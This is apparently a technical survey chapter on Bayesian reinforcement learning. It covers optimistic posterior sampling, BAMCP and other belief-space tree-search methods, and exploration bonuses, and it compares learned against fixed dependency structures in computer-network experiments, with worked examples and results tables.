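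1. Add an imaginary state that gives a reward of 2 at every step, when real rewards are at most 1, and that the agent never leaves.
2. Start every row with a few imaginary transitions to this state and no other prior counts.
3. Before each episode, divide all counts by a factor $\kappa$ and draw $J$ rows for each state, action and step of the episode.
4. Work backwards from the end of the episode, using for each row whichever draw gives the highest expected value.
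5. Follow the resulting policy for the episode and update the counts.

The proof considers one row at a time. If the widening is large enough, each draw of a row is optimistic with a probability of at least 8%, regardless of the number of states. All $J$ draws then miss with probability at most $0.92^J$, which shrinks so fast that a logarithmic number of draws covers every row in every episode:

$$J=\left\lceil 12.1\,\ln\frac{2SAHN}{\delta}\right\rceil,$$

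where $N$ is the number of episodes. For 500 episodes of twenty steps and a failure chance of 10%, this gives 178 draws for RiverSwim, with its six states and two actions, and 261 for ten machines in a flat table. The number of states goes up by a factor of 170, and the number of draws by less than half.

With high probability, the regret in any such environment is at most the sum of two terms, up to logarithmic factors. The main term, of order $\sqrt{H^3SAN}$, matches the lower bound. The second, of order $H^3S^2A$, does not grow with $N$, but on RiverSwim the main term exceeds it only after about 3.5 million episodes, ignoring logarithms. The widening is also severe, since $\kappa$ is about 75 for the 500 episodes above and a thousand real visits therefore count as about thirteen.

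The OPSRL experiments used much milder settings, with eight draws, one imaginary transition and no widening. On a 10×10 grid with episodes of 50 steps, varying the number of draws $J$ from 1 to 32 made little difference to regret, averaged over four runs. OPSRL did about as well as PSRL, and the data took slightly longer to outweigh the optimistic prior than a uniform one. These results suggest that a practical agent can often do without the many draws and the widening used in the proof. They don't contradict the chain experiment, since a grid with a single reward and no penalties is a different problem, but they weaken the case for a large $K$ in general.

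Xu and colleagues later extended the method to shortest-path problems, in which the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Episodes have no fixed length, and a bad policy may never reach the goal, so the number of draws cannot depend on a horizon known beforehand. In OPSRL-SSP, the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the time elapsed. This makes the failure chance at time $t$ proportional to $1/t^2$, so the chances add up to a finite total. Over $N$ episodes the regret is of order $B_\star\sqrt{SAN}+B_\star S^2A$, where $B_\star$ is an upper limit on the optimal policy's expected cost. The leading term matches the lower bound and is a factor of $\sqrt S$ better than the earlier bound for plain posterior sampling on these problems. The algorithm needs to know $B_\star$ in advance, which is a restriction in an unexplored environment.

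### Choosing K

For a row with plenty of data, the number of draws has a modest effect. If the uncertainty about the row's value is roughly normal, the best of five draws lies on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.5 and the best of fifty 2.2. Going from 5 to 50 draws therefore multiplies the planning time by ten but less than doubles the optimism. The number of draws matters more for rare possibilities, such as a 5% chance that an untried action is excellent.

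The number of models to sample should therefore depend on the possible losses. Sampling five to ten is reasonable if a failed trial does little harm and the agent will use what it learns many times. If a trial can do serious harm, or the situation may not recur, one model is safer than five, and planning over the agent's own future beliefs is better still. The computer network needs little deliberate exploration, so there is little reason to use a large $K$ there, and a planner that always picks the most favourable wiring underestimates how fast failures spread.

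An agent that samples too few models misses rewards. Repeated runs settle on different policies with clearly different returns, and some actions stay untried even though their posteriors are still wide. To check for this, the designer can draw a few hundred new models and count how many give a neglected action a higher value than the action the agent takes. If a tenth of them do, and the agent has still not tried the neglected action after a long run, it needs to sample more models or sample them more often.

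With too many samples, the agent keeps returning to actions with low average reward, and the merged model's predicted value stays far above the reward that the agent collects. Some gap is normal early on, but it should close as the counts grow. The designer can also measure the effect of $K$ directly by drawing a few hundred MDPs from the prior, running the agent on each with $K$ set to 1, 5 and 10, and comparing the discounted rewards. Castronovo and colleagues do something similar when they compare algorithms, and they repeat the test with MDPs from a slightly different distribution to find out which methods tolerate a wrong prior. Repeating the test makes sense here too, because a value of $K$ that works well only under the exact prior is a poor choice for a real environment.

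## Searching ahead at each step with sampled models

PSRL and BOSS pick the action that looks best in one or several sampled models. Neither calculates what the agent will know after acting, so neither can predict whether trying an action will yield useful information. A lookahead search calculates this by simulating an action from the current state and posterior, updating the posterior as though the simulated outcome had really happened, and continuing from there.

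In the earlier gamble, an action gives either −5 every time or 1 every time, and the alternative gives 0. The search tree has one branch in which the agent learns that the action gives 1 and keeps taking it, and another in which it learns that the action gives −5 and stops. The search therefore values a trial at 7.5 if the agent faces the choice at every step and at −2 if it never faces the choice again, whereas BOSS gambles in both cases.

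This works only if the simulation updates the posterior as it runs. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that planning with a frozen posterior solves a different decision problem. With a frozen posterior, the action above is worth −2 no matter how often it recurs.

The search also only needs to consider belief states that the agent could reach from its current one. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005), in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization*, contrast this with computing a policy for all belief states in advance, which allows fast decisions but can't be equally accurate for all of them. Searching online, however, requires a lot of computation before every action.

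### A depth-limited search, line by line

The planner that Ross and Pineau used for the computer network is a single function that calls itself. Its inputs are a state $s$, a belief $b$ (the ten weighted wirings and their counts), a remaining depth $d$ and a number of samples $N$. It works as follows:

1. If $d=0$, return a quick estimate of the value of $s$ and stop.
2. Otherwise, take each action $a$ in turn and start its total at the immediate reward $R(s,a)$.
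3. Pick one of the stored wirings at random, with probability equal to its weight, and draw a next state $s'$ from it.
4. Update the weights and counts as though the move from $s$ to $s'$ had really happened. This gives a new belief $b'$.
5. Call the function on $s'$ and $b'$ with depth $d-1$, multiply the result by $\gamma/N$ and add it to the total.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are $N$ samples for this action, then go on to the next action.
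7. Return the largest total. At the top of the tree, also return the action that achieved it.

The line of ten computers has eleven actions, and Ross and Pineau used $N=5$ and a depth of 2. Each belief state therefore has $11 \times 5 = 55$ successors, and the tree has $55^2=3{,}025$ leaves. For every real move, the agent simulates 3,080 moves and updates all ten wirings after each one. A depth of 3 would need $55^3=166{,}375$ leaves. The search with structure learning took 100 milliseconds per action on average, so one more level would take over five seconds per action.

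The number of leaves does not depend on the number of states. An exact calculation would average over up to 1,024 next states for each action, but the search uses five samples instead. A network with a billion joint states would still give a tree with 3,025 leaves if it also had eleven actions.

For the estimate in step 1, Ross and Pineau used the best immediate reward at the leaf. This is the number of running machines, because doing nothing has no penalty. The search counts the reward now, after one action and after two, so a tree of depth 2 gives a three-step horizon.

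The third reward changes the decision in this problem. Suppose an isolated machine is down. Rebooting it gives −1 now and 1 at the next step, which the discount factor reduces to 0.95. A search of depth 1 stops there, with a total of −0.05 against 0 for doing nothing, so it would never reboot anything. A search of depth 2 adds another reward of $0.95^2\times\frac{29}{30}=0.87$, which raises the total to 0.82 and makes rebooting the better choice. This estimate is far below the true value of 16.8, but the decision is right.

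### What a three-step horizon misses

A short horizon gives the wrong answer when an action's benefit comes after the last reward that the search counts. In the gamble that recurs at every step, the gains outweigh the average loss of 2 only if the search counts at least five later steps. Ross and Pineau's search counts two, so it would not choose the gamble, which is worth 7.5. With 55 successors per belief state, a search tree of depth 5 would have about 500 million leaves.

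The same thing happens with a choice between a coin of known bias and one the agent has never flipped, with prior counts of (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.95, a Bayes-optimal agent prefers the new coin if the known one lands heads less than 76% of the time. For a planner with a three-step horizon, the threshold is 59%. If the known coin lands heads 65% of the time, this planner never flips the new one.

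A shallow search also has trouble when rewards are far away. In the corridor with ten steps to either end, a three-step search finds no reward in any branch, so every action gets the same value.

These difficulties don't arise in the computer network, because reboots bring reward quickly and the agent learns about failures without giving up reward for the information. Guez and colleagues remark that the search's small depth and branching presumably limited how much Ross and Pineau's agent could gain from planning over its beliefs.

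Five samples per action are also too few to rank similar actions reliably. Suppose an end machine and an inner machine on the line are both down. Rebooting the inner machine first is better by about 0.08 over three steps, because it protects two neighbours instead of one. But random failures among the five sampled next states give each estimate a standard deviation of roughly 0.6, so the search ranks the two reboots correctly only slightly more than half the time. This did not matter much on the line, where Ross and Pineau's agent still reached the optimal return.

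### Spending the same budget unevenly

This kind of search descends from sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 1999. Sparse sampling builds the full tree to a depth $d$ with $C$ samples per action, which takes $(AC)^d$ nodes, where $A$ is the number of actions. With enough samples and depth, the result is provably close to optimal, however many states there are. But with a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 58 steps away still keeps 5% of its value, and a tree that deep has $55^{58}$, or about $10^{101}$, nodes when $AC = 55$.

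Much of a full tree is wasted on poor actions. If one machine is down, the only sensible actions are to reboot it or to do nothing, but the search also tries rebooting each of the nine running machines. Of the 3,025 leaves, only 100 follow two sensible actions in a row. If the search left out the other actions, it could go one level deeper with 1,000 leaves.

Wang and colleagues' Bayesian sparse sampling grows the tree one node at a time until it reaches a fixed budget. Each pass starts at the root and moves down the tree. At a decision node, the method uses Thompson sampling: it draws a model from that node's belief and follows the action that is best in that model. At an outcome node, it either adds a newly sampled outcome or continues down an existing branch. Promising actions therefore get more nodes, and actions that are best in almost none of the sampled models get hardly any. Thompson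 sampling only decides where the tree grows, and the agent chooses its real action from the finished tree.

The tree now has leaves at different depths, which would bias the comparison between them, so the method multiplies the best expected reward at each leaf by the number of decisions left. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no final step, the equivalent multiplier is 20. In the computer network, even a depth-1 search would then reboot a failed machine, because a running machine at a leaf would count for 20 instead of 1. This overstates the value, since machines fail, but it gives the right decision with much less computation than a deeper tree.

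Wang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary sparse sampling at the same number of nodes, on tasks of up to twenty decisions. With five independent options, the two performed about equally well, and both beat the methods that don't look ahead. Wang and colleagues' uneven tree was clearly better when actions came from a continuous range and similar actions had similar rewards. A weakness is that their method has to solve a model at every decision node it passes. That is easy for options without states, but for ten machines in a flat table it would take millions of multiplications at every node.

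Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, instead direct the search with BFS3, an algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every belief state in the tree. At each node, the search follows the action with the highest upper bound. It then moves to the sampled next state with the widest gap between its bounds, with each gap weighted by how often the state was sampled. At a new node it samples $C$ outcomes for each action, then tightens the bounds on the way back to the root. If one action has bounds of 5 and 9 and another has bounds of 2 and 4.8, the search never needs to look at the second again.

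With enough passes, BFS3 agrees with full sparse sampling, and Asmuth and Littman prove that, under certain conditions, the agent is close to Bayes-optimal at all but a polynomial number of steps. With $t$ passes, BFS3 draws at most $t\,d\,A^2C^2$ samples per decision. For the ten machines with five samples per action, a depth of 15 and 500 passes, this bound is 22.7 million samples.

In Wumpus World, a 4×4 maze with hidden pits and a monster, the agent can only feel a breeze or smell a stench from adjacent cells. With a depth of 15, the average reward over 1,000 attempts rose with the budget, from 0.267 for 500 passes per step to 0.358 for 1,000 and 0.499 for 5,000. An earlier method that adds a tuned reward bonus for uncertainty and does not search over beliefs scored 0.508.

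### Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning

The methods above all update beliefs inside the tree, which is slow for anything more complicated than Dirichlet counts. In 2012 Guez and colleagues removed these updates. Their algorithm, Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of an action by averaging the returns of many simulated runs. For each simulation, it does the following:

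1. Draw one transition model from the current posterior and use it for the whole simulation.
2. At each belief state already in the tree, choose the action that maximises the score below, then draw the next state from the sampled model.
3. On reaching a belief state that is not yet in the tree, add it.
4. Continue from there with a simple default policy, called the rollout policy, until the remaining rewards are too heavily discounted to matter.
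5. Add up the discounted rewards, and update the average return of every action taken inside the tree.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. The score in step 2 is

$$Q(s,h,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s,h)}{N(s,h,a)}},$$

where $h$ is the history of states and actions so far, $Q$ is the action's average return at this node, $N(s,h)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the node, $N(s,h,a)$ is the number that chose $a$ there, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a node. Eighty chose the first action and got an average return of 10, and twenty chose the second and got 9.5. With $c=3$, the scores are 10.72 and 10.94, so the next simulation tries the second action. The search concentrates on good actions but returns to the others now and then.

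Searching deeper adds little work in this scheme, because each extra level adds one step to each simulation instead of multiplying the number of leaves by 55. If rewards are at most 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and the search ignores rewards worth less than 0.01 after discounting, each simulation runs for 90 steps.

### Why the search does not need Bayes' rule

Root sampling keeps one model for a whole simulation, even when the simulated agent sees evidence against it. The search still accounts for that evidence, because simulations reach a node more often under models that make the outcomes leading to it more likely.

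Suppose there are two equally likely models, and some action produces an alarm with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Out of 1,000 simulations that take this action, about 500 use each model. The alarm sounds in 450 simulations with the first model and 50 with the second. At the node after the alarm, 450 of the 500 simulations, or 90%, carry the first model. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

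$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9.$$

If the agent repeats the action there, the alarm sounds again in $450\times0.9+50\times0.1=410$ of the 500 simulations, or 82%. This is the correct prediction, since $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. A planner that used the average model and never updated it would predict 50% every time.

Guez and colleagues prove in general that each node receives models in proportion to their posterior probability given the history that leads to the node. The proof requires the choice of action inside the tree to depend only on the history and not on the sampled model. If the search repeated the action only when it had sampled the first model, every simulation beyond that point would use the first model, and the search would plan as if that model were certain when the agent could not know this.

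With root sampling, $K$ simulations of $T$ steps need $K$ draws from the posterior, instead of a belief update at each of the $KT$ steps. This saves little computation for Dirichlet counts, where an update adds one to a single entry. It can save much more for clusters of states or unknown dependency structures, because each new belief may need its own Markov chain, while a single chain at the root can supply all the models. In their later experiments, Guez and colleagues ran only a couple of sweeps of the sampler between simulations, and they suggest drawing from a pool of stored models that the agent slowly renews.

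A node that few simulations reach approximates the posterior poorly. If five simulations reach it, five sampled models represent the agent's entire belief there.

### Lazy sampling, learned rollouts and convergence

Drawing a complete model for every simulation would still be wasteful, because a flat table for ten machines has 1,024 rows per action and a 90-step simulation uses at most 90 rows. BAMCP therefore draws a row only when the simulation needs it, which Guez and colleagues call lazy sampling. On a maze with 264 states, this made the search 35 times faster. If rows depend on something shared, such as the network's wiring, the algorithm draws the shared part first and then the rows as needed.

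Lazy sampling also allows models with infinitely many parameters. Guez and colleagues tested an endless grid in which every row and column has its own hidden tendency to contain rewards. The agent can never sample the whole model, but each simulation needs only the cells it visits. BAMCP earned more reward with more planning time. It also earned more with the correct prior than with one that swapped the row and column parameters.

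The rollout policy determines the first value estimate of every new node. A random policy is enough if rewards are common, but it rarely completes a long task. BAMCP learns action values from the agent's real transitions using Q-learning, which does not need a model. In rollouts it follows these values half the time and otherwise acts at random, because always following them would make the search favour what the agent already knows.

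Given enough simulations, the value at the root converges to the Bayes-optimal value, up to a small error from cutting off distant rewards. The theorem suggests a constant $c$ above $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. For rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, that threshold is 20. The experiments used $c=3$ and gave similar results with 0.5, 1 and 5. There is no useful bound for a limited number of simulations, and the search can take a long time to find a good policy in an otherwise poor part of the tree. Convergence is also slow when two actions are nearly equal, but choosing the worse one then loses little value. In one test with a known and an unknown option, the best two values were 10.088 and 10.084.

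### BAMCP against other methods

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with BFS3, with SBOSS, which merges several sampled models, and with the exploration bonus that Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proposed as a cheap alternative to search. The double loop has 9 states, and the agent earns more if it goes all the way round the better loop. The two grids have a single reward in the corner opposite the start. In the maze the agent collects flags and delivers them to a goal. The figures are total rewards, with a limit on planning time per step:

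| Method | Double loop (0.25 s) | 5×5 grid (1 s) | 10×10 grid (1 s) | Maze, 264 states (1.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 241 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
| Exploration bonus | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 185 |

BAMCP's advantage was small on the two easy problems and large on the other two. The comparison was fair to the other methods, since the table gives each method's best result over a range of settings, while BAMCP used the same constant $c$ throughout. The methods were also scored on total reward, although BAMCP maximises discounted reward. But on the maze, a Bayesian form of Q-learning from 1998 had already scored 818, though there is no record of its computing time.

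The agent gets no reward in the maze until it has completed a long sequence of moves. BFS3 did badly there because all its upper bounds stay too high until the search has expanded the whole tree to that depth, even if one simulation happens to solve the maze. BAMCP averages actual returns, so after one successful simulation, later ones immediately start to favor the same path. BAMCP improved steadily with more planning time, whereas SBOSS did worse when it drew more samples because it became too optimistic.

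Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested BAMCP on longer versions of the double loop, keeping Guez and colleagues' 10,000 simulations per step. BAMCP's performance dropped quickly once the loops had more than four states each, and with ten states per loop it did no better than simple Q-learning.

They found the cause in problems where observing a reward reduces the agent's return. In one, the agent chooses between two options that succeed 20% and 80% of the time, and each observation reduces its return by 0.5. With 30 choices to make, a Bayes-optimal agent observes the first few rewards. BAMCP almost never did, even with 200,000 simulations per step. An observation is worthwhile only if the agent uses it in later choices, and BAMCP's rollouts don't learn from earlier results in the same simulation. If an option succeeds ten times out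 of ten in a simulation, the rollout is still as likely to choose the other one as before. The search therefore undervalues observations, the agent doesn't make them, and the Q-learner behind the rollouts gets no data to improve.

Schulze and Evans developed BAMCP++, in which the rollout policy continues to learn during each simulation and the search runs several rollouts from a new node before it starts to favour some of its actions. BAMCP++ was close to optimal on the two-option problem with more than 15 choices. On 25 random problems with five states and three actions, it scored 60.2 on average, against 55.7 for a simple rule that accepts a penalty to observe each action the first few times. But on a ten-state problem lasting 250 steps, it scored 32.9 and the simple rule scored 42.9. The search used the same number of simulations there as on the smaller problems, although the tree was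 much larger.

### The mushroom task

In the mushroom task, eating a mushroom gives a reward of 5 if it is edible and −15 if it is not, and about half of the mushrooms are edible. The expected immediate reward from eating is positive only if the mushroom is edible with a probability above 75%, so an agent that plans with its average estimates starts by ignoring every mushroom. Ignoring a mushroom doesn't reveal whether it was edible, so the agent never learns and its total reward is exactly 0.

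Guez and colleagues gave BAMCP and Thompson sampling the same statistical model, which assumes that mushrooms come in an unknown number of types, each with its own typical colours, smells and chance of being poisonous. The records did not arise this way, so the model is wrong to some degree. With no initial data, BAMCP, which planned over its beliefs, still beat Thompson sampling. Starting with five or fifteen labelled examples helped Thompson sampling a lot, but BAMCP still did better with the same examples.

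A second experiment removed the mismatch between model and environment. It used the tasks with three untested options, which could give rewards of 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, and the agent could skip any task. The average reward from an untested option is −0.8, so exploring is worthwhile only if what the agent learns applies to later tasks. When there were few types of task, BAMCP explored and ended with a positive total reward. When almost every task was of a new type, it skipped more of them and ended near 0. Thompson sampling was too optimistic and did poorly throughout.

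These experiments show the benefit of valuing information correctly when mistakes are heavily penalized. They provide less evidence about long-range planning, because each choice has an immediate outcome and doesn't affect which mushroom comes next. BAMCP also used 60,000 simulations per step in the second experiment, whereas Thompson sampling needs a single sampled model. Guez and colleagues leave open which kinds of problem justify the extra computation, and note that simple methods do well on some, such as choosing among independent options with very little discounting.

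### Exploration bonuses

Kolter and Ng's method avoids searching over beliefs. It freezes the posterior, solves the single MDP with the expected probabilities, and adds a bonus to the reward of every action that the agent has rarely tried:

$$\tilde V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{1+n(s,a)}+\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s')\Big].$$

Here $\bar P$ is the expected transition model, $n(s,a)$ is the sum of the Dirichlet counts for $(s,a)$, including the starting counts, and $\beta$ is a constant. Planning takes no more computation than solving one known MDP.

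The agent again chooses between the coin known to land heads 55% of the time and the unflipped coin with counts of (1, 1). With $\beta=0.5$, it values the unflipped coin at 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.67 and tries it. After tails, that value falls to 0.33 + 0.5/4 = 0.46, and the agent switches to the known coin. A Bayes-optimal agent with two flips does the same.

Kolter and Ng proved that with $\beta=2H^2$, where $H$ is the planning horizon, the method is within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal policy at all but about $SAH^6/\epsilon^2$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof uses the fact that when the counts add up to $n$, one more observation changes the probabilities in the expected distribution by at most $2/(1+n)$ in total. A bonus that shrinks at the same rate therefore covers whatever the agent could gain by updating its beliefs.

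They also proved that, in some environments, any bonus that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ can leave the agent taking a slightly inferior action forever. This can happen with their own bonus. It can also happen with the Bayes-optimal policy, because the reward gained from more exploration within the horizon would not make up for the reward lost while exploring. On the five-state chain with a horizon of 6, the theory requires $\beta=72$, but 2.5 worked best in their experiments. With that value, their method beat one whose bonus shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

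The weakness of a bonus is that it depends on how often the agent has tried an action, not on whether what it learns will be useful. In the gamble with an average result of −2 and starting counts of (1, 1), the bonus is $\beta/3$. If $\beta$ is above 6, the agent gambles even when the choice will never come up again, and if it is below 6, the agent refuses even when the choice comes up at every step and a trial is worth 7.5, so no single $\beta$ is right for both cases. This is consistent with the benchmark, where Guez and colleagues had to find a different best value for each problem.

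### Search methods from 2026

Recent work has mostly extended BAMCP to new kinds of task or replaced parts of it with learned components. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, plan for goals that depend on a sequence of states, such as reaching the exit without ever entering the flooded room. They translate the goal into a small automaton that tracks progress and add its state to each node of the search tree. When a simulation reaches an automaton state from which the goal is impossible, it stops and returns 0. In their experiments, this planner satisfied its goals more often than standard BAMCP. It also needed less data than model-free methods, which struggle because the reward comes only when the whole task is complete.

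*VariBASed* replaces the tree with a set of simulated histories that run in parallel on a graphics processor, and uses a neural network to represent beliefs. It reports that larger planning budgets improved both data efficiency and running time. Learned components can also mislead a search. *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues, 2024) found that using estimates of a value network's uncertainty made tree search much more effective when those estimates were accurate, but that two popular methods for learning them produced estimates too inaccurate to help.

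Another approach is to stop the tree from growing exponentially. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026), which plans in a known MDP, arranges the sampled states in layers so that one state can have parents in many branches. Sharing is harder in a search over beliefs, because two branches can share a node only if both the state and the counts match. Guez and colleagues tried merging histories with equal counts in BAMCP and found only a marginal improvement.

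### Choosing depth, branching and number of simulations

The search has to be deep enough to reach the benefit of even the most heavily penalized action that the agent should sometimes take. A reboot needs two steps after the decision, the recurring gamble needs five, and the corridor needs ten. An exhaustive tree can't go far beyond these depths, so the designer should find the minimum depth first and then use a better value estimate at the leaves, such as the multiplied reward of Wang and colleagues. Ross and Pineau suggest keeping an approximate value function for each sampled wiring. In BAMCP, the discount factor can set the depth, since a factor of 0.95 leaves rewards more than 45 steps away with less than 10% of their value.

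If the search depth is too small, the agent never accepts a short-term loss, so it leaves failed machines down and never runs a test that lowers its immediate reward. The designer can check the depth by raising it by one or two on a sample of belief states and counting how often the chosen action changes.

The branching number must be large enough for the samples to include the outcomes that matter. An outcome with probability 0.1 is missing from a set of five samples about 59% of the time. Too few samples also make the search overconfident, because it picks the largest of several noisy totals. With eleven equally good actions and a standard deviation of 0.6 in each estimate, the best-looking action appears about 0.95 better than it is, and the error builds up from level to level. A designer can detect this by planning several times from the same belief state with different random numbers.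 If the chosen action keeps changing and the predicted values are well above the rewards the agent collects, the branching number is too small. If the environment is nearly deterministic, two or three samples may be enough, and more would only use computation that could go toward a deeper search.

The accuracy of BAMCP's averages depends on the number of simulations, $N$. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) notes that the error of such averages shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many simulations. If the returns of single simulations have a standard deviation of 5, the search needs about 20,000 simulations of each of two actions to estimate the difference between them with a standard error of 0.05.

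With too few simulations, the agent tends to act as though its beliefs will never change, because the branches in which it uses new information get too few visits to affect the average. In Schulze and Evans's experiments, such an agent would not give up reward to make observations. Another sign of too few simulations is that performance rises when more are run, as in Wumpus World. The designer should check the rollout policy before adding simulations, because even 200,000 may not be enough if rollouts never use what the simulation has revealed.

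The most direct way to test whether BAMCP runs enough simulations is to try it on a small problem with a known answer. The Bayes-optimal decision can be computed exactly for a choice between independent options, and Guez and colleagues used this to check how often BAMCP chose correctly at different numbers of simulations. An operator could run the same check with the real task's discount factor, since a number of simulations that is too small for the test problem is unlikely to be enough for ten machines.

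## Measuring what an unstructured model costs

Ross and Pineau tested how much a model's structure matters by keeping the search fixed and changing only the model it samples from. One agent had to learn how the machines in a network were connected. Another started with the true connections and learned only the probabilities. A third used the complete-parent model, in which every machine depends on all the others. They recorded each agent's return, distribution error and structure error as it learned.

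### Return, distribution error and structure error

The return is the reward the agent collects. Distribution error compares the learned next-state probabilities with the true ones:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\sum_{s\in S}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\hat P_j(s'_i\mid s)-P(s'_i\mid s)\big\|_1$$

Here $p_j$ is the weight of sampled graph $j$, $\hat P_j$ is the forecast from that graph's counts, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences for "up" and "down". If the forecast failure probability is 0.05 and the true value is 0.03, the distance is 0.04. On the ten-machine line, an agent that forecasts 50% for everything starts at about 9,030.

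The sum gives all 1,024 joint states the same weight. A good operator often has every machine running, but that state contributes only 9.3 to the starting total, slightly less than the state in which all ten machines are down. An operator who never lets more than three machines be down at once sees at most 176 joint states. A complete-parent model that is perfect in those states and empty elsewhere still has 83% of its initial distribution error. The operator's return can therefore be high even when the model's distribution error is large.

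The measure also averages the errors of the sampled graphs instead of taking the error of their average forecast. If two equally weighted graphs put a failure probability at 0.013 and 0.053 when the truth is 0.033, the planner samples failures at the right rate, but the measured error is 0.04. Because the measure compares one machine at a time, a model that misses simultaneous failures from a shared power supply can still have a measured error of zero.

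Structure error counts the entries that differ between the true and the sampled parent graphs, again weighted by $p_j$. Links run both ways, so each wrong link counts twice. On the line, a wiring drawn from the uniform prior has an average error of 45, and the complete-parent graph has an error of 72. Missing and extra links add the same amount to the error, although an extra link only slows learning and a missing one makes some forecasts permanently wrong.

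### Three networks under the same search

Ross and Pineau ran each agent 50 times for 1,500 steps on each network. The dense network has two groups of six machines. Every machine has a link to every other machine in its group, and the two groups are also connected.

| Network | Machines | Joint states | Sampled graphs | Next states sampled per action | Planning time, learned graph | Planning time, fixed graph |
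|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 5 | 100 ms | 19 ms |
| Tree | 13 | 8,192 | 8 | 4 | 153 ms | 29 ms |
| Dense | 12 | 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 120 ms | 22 ms |

On the line, the agent that learned the wiring and the agent that received it both reached the optimal return within about 200 steps, and their distribution errors fell equally fast. The sampled wirings still contained errors after 1,500 steps but predicted the next states about as well as the true wiring. The complete-parent agent took much longer to earn a good return and to learn the dynamics.

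On the tree, the complete-parent agent had not improved after 1,500 steps, whereas the agent that learned the wiring reached the optimum after a few hundred. The complete-parent model has 8,192 rows for each machine, and 1,500 steps can reach at most 18% of them. In an empty row, the agent's model gives a failed machine an even chance of recovering by itself. A reboot lowers the reward by 1 and raises the chance of the machine running at the next step from 50% to 100%, which is worth only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The state after that probably has an empty row as well, so the search finds no further benefit. If the search computed exact averages, it would leave the machine down. This probably explains part of the flat return. For a leaf of the tree, the model with the true wiring has only two rows that describe a failed machine, so the agent can learn from a couple of failures that machines don't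 recover unaided, whereas the complete-parent model has 4,096 such rows.

Learning the graph made planning take about five times as long on every network. Over a full run on the line network, planning took 150 seconds instead of 29. An operator who acts once a minute would not notice the difference, but a controller with 20 milliseconds per decision could only use a fixed graph.

### Why a wrong graph can beat the right one

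On the dense network, surprisingly, the agent that learned the wiring learned the dynamics much faster than the agent given the true wiring, even though its learned graphs were still far from correct.

The true wiring is a disadvantage here because it has so many rows. A machine with five neighbours in its group has 32 rows for when it is running and 32 for when it is down, and all of them start at 50%. That starting estimate differs from the true probability of the machine running by an average of 0.25 in the running rows, 0.5 in the down rows and 0.37 overall.

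A graph in which each machine depends only on itself is much too simple, but it gives each machine a table of only two rows, which fill within a few steps. Suppose the agent has learned from them that a running machine survives with probability 0.87 and that a failed one stays down. The survival probability is wrong whenever the number of failed neighbours is not exactly one, by 0.13 on average, but the prediction for failed machines is right in all 32 cases. The overall error is 0.06, about a sixth of the error with the correct but empty table. An agent with the true wiring has to learn separately in each of those 32 cases, for every machine, that a failed machine stays failed.

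The simple graph's error stays at 0.06 however much data arrives, whereas the true wiring's error eventually goes to zero. An agent that learns the wiring can start with few links and add more as evidence builds up. With more data it earned about the same return as the agent with the true wiring, but its distribution error stayed lower. This fits the measure, which counts rows even when they have no data. A competent operator rarely lets most of a group fail, so many rows of the true table probably stayed empty until the end of the run. The starting counts may also have raised the true wiring's error, since with six parents a single observation moves a forecast from 50% to 99%.

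*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) makes a similar argument for a simpler problem, in which an agent sets the values of a few variables to increase a reward without knowing which variables cause which.

### How far the network results carry

Ross and Pineau gave their agents a lot of prior knowledge. The agents knew that influence runs both ways, so data on either of two machines could reveal a link between them. They also knew what a reboot does. Without that knowledge, the general form of the method would have kept a separate graph for each of the eleven actions and learned each graph only from the steps in which the agent took that action.

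Every model in the comparison could also represent the true dynamics, because the simulated machines fail independently given the current state. The experiments therefore don't measure how much worse the structured agents would do in a network where shared power or software makes machines fail together.

The largest network had 13 machines and therefore 78 possible links. With 100 machines there are 4,950, and a random walk that flips one link at a time takes far longer to reach good wirings.

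The baseline is the complete-parent model, which is much smaller than a flat table, so the experiments probably understate the disadvantage of having no structure at all. But the baseline's tiny starting counts make it overconfident, and counts of (1, 1) might have narrowed the gap. Ross and Pineau tested neither a flat table nor counts of (1, 1). Their result is strong evidence that structure helps on sparse networks, but not a reliable measure of how much.

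### Shared and separate parameters in a chain

The five-state chain gives a cleaner measurement, because Asmuth and colleagues changed only how much the agent knew about its parameters. Moving forward pays nothing until the last state, where it pays 10 each time, and returning to the start always pays 2. Depending on the prior, the agent has one, two or 40 numbers to learn. The figures are total rewards over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs, with standard errors of 20 to 50:

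| Method | One shared slip probability | One per action | All separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 3657 | 3651 | 3003 |
| BEETLE | 3650 | 3648 | 1754 |
| Acting on the expected model | 3642 | 3257 | 3078 |
| RAM-RMAX | 3404 | 3383 | 2810 |
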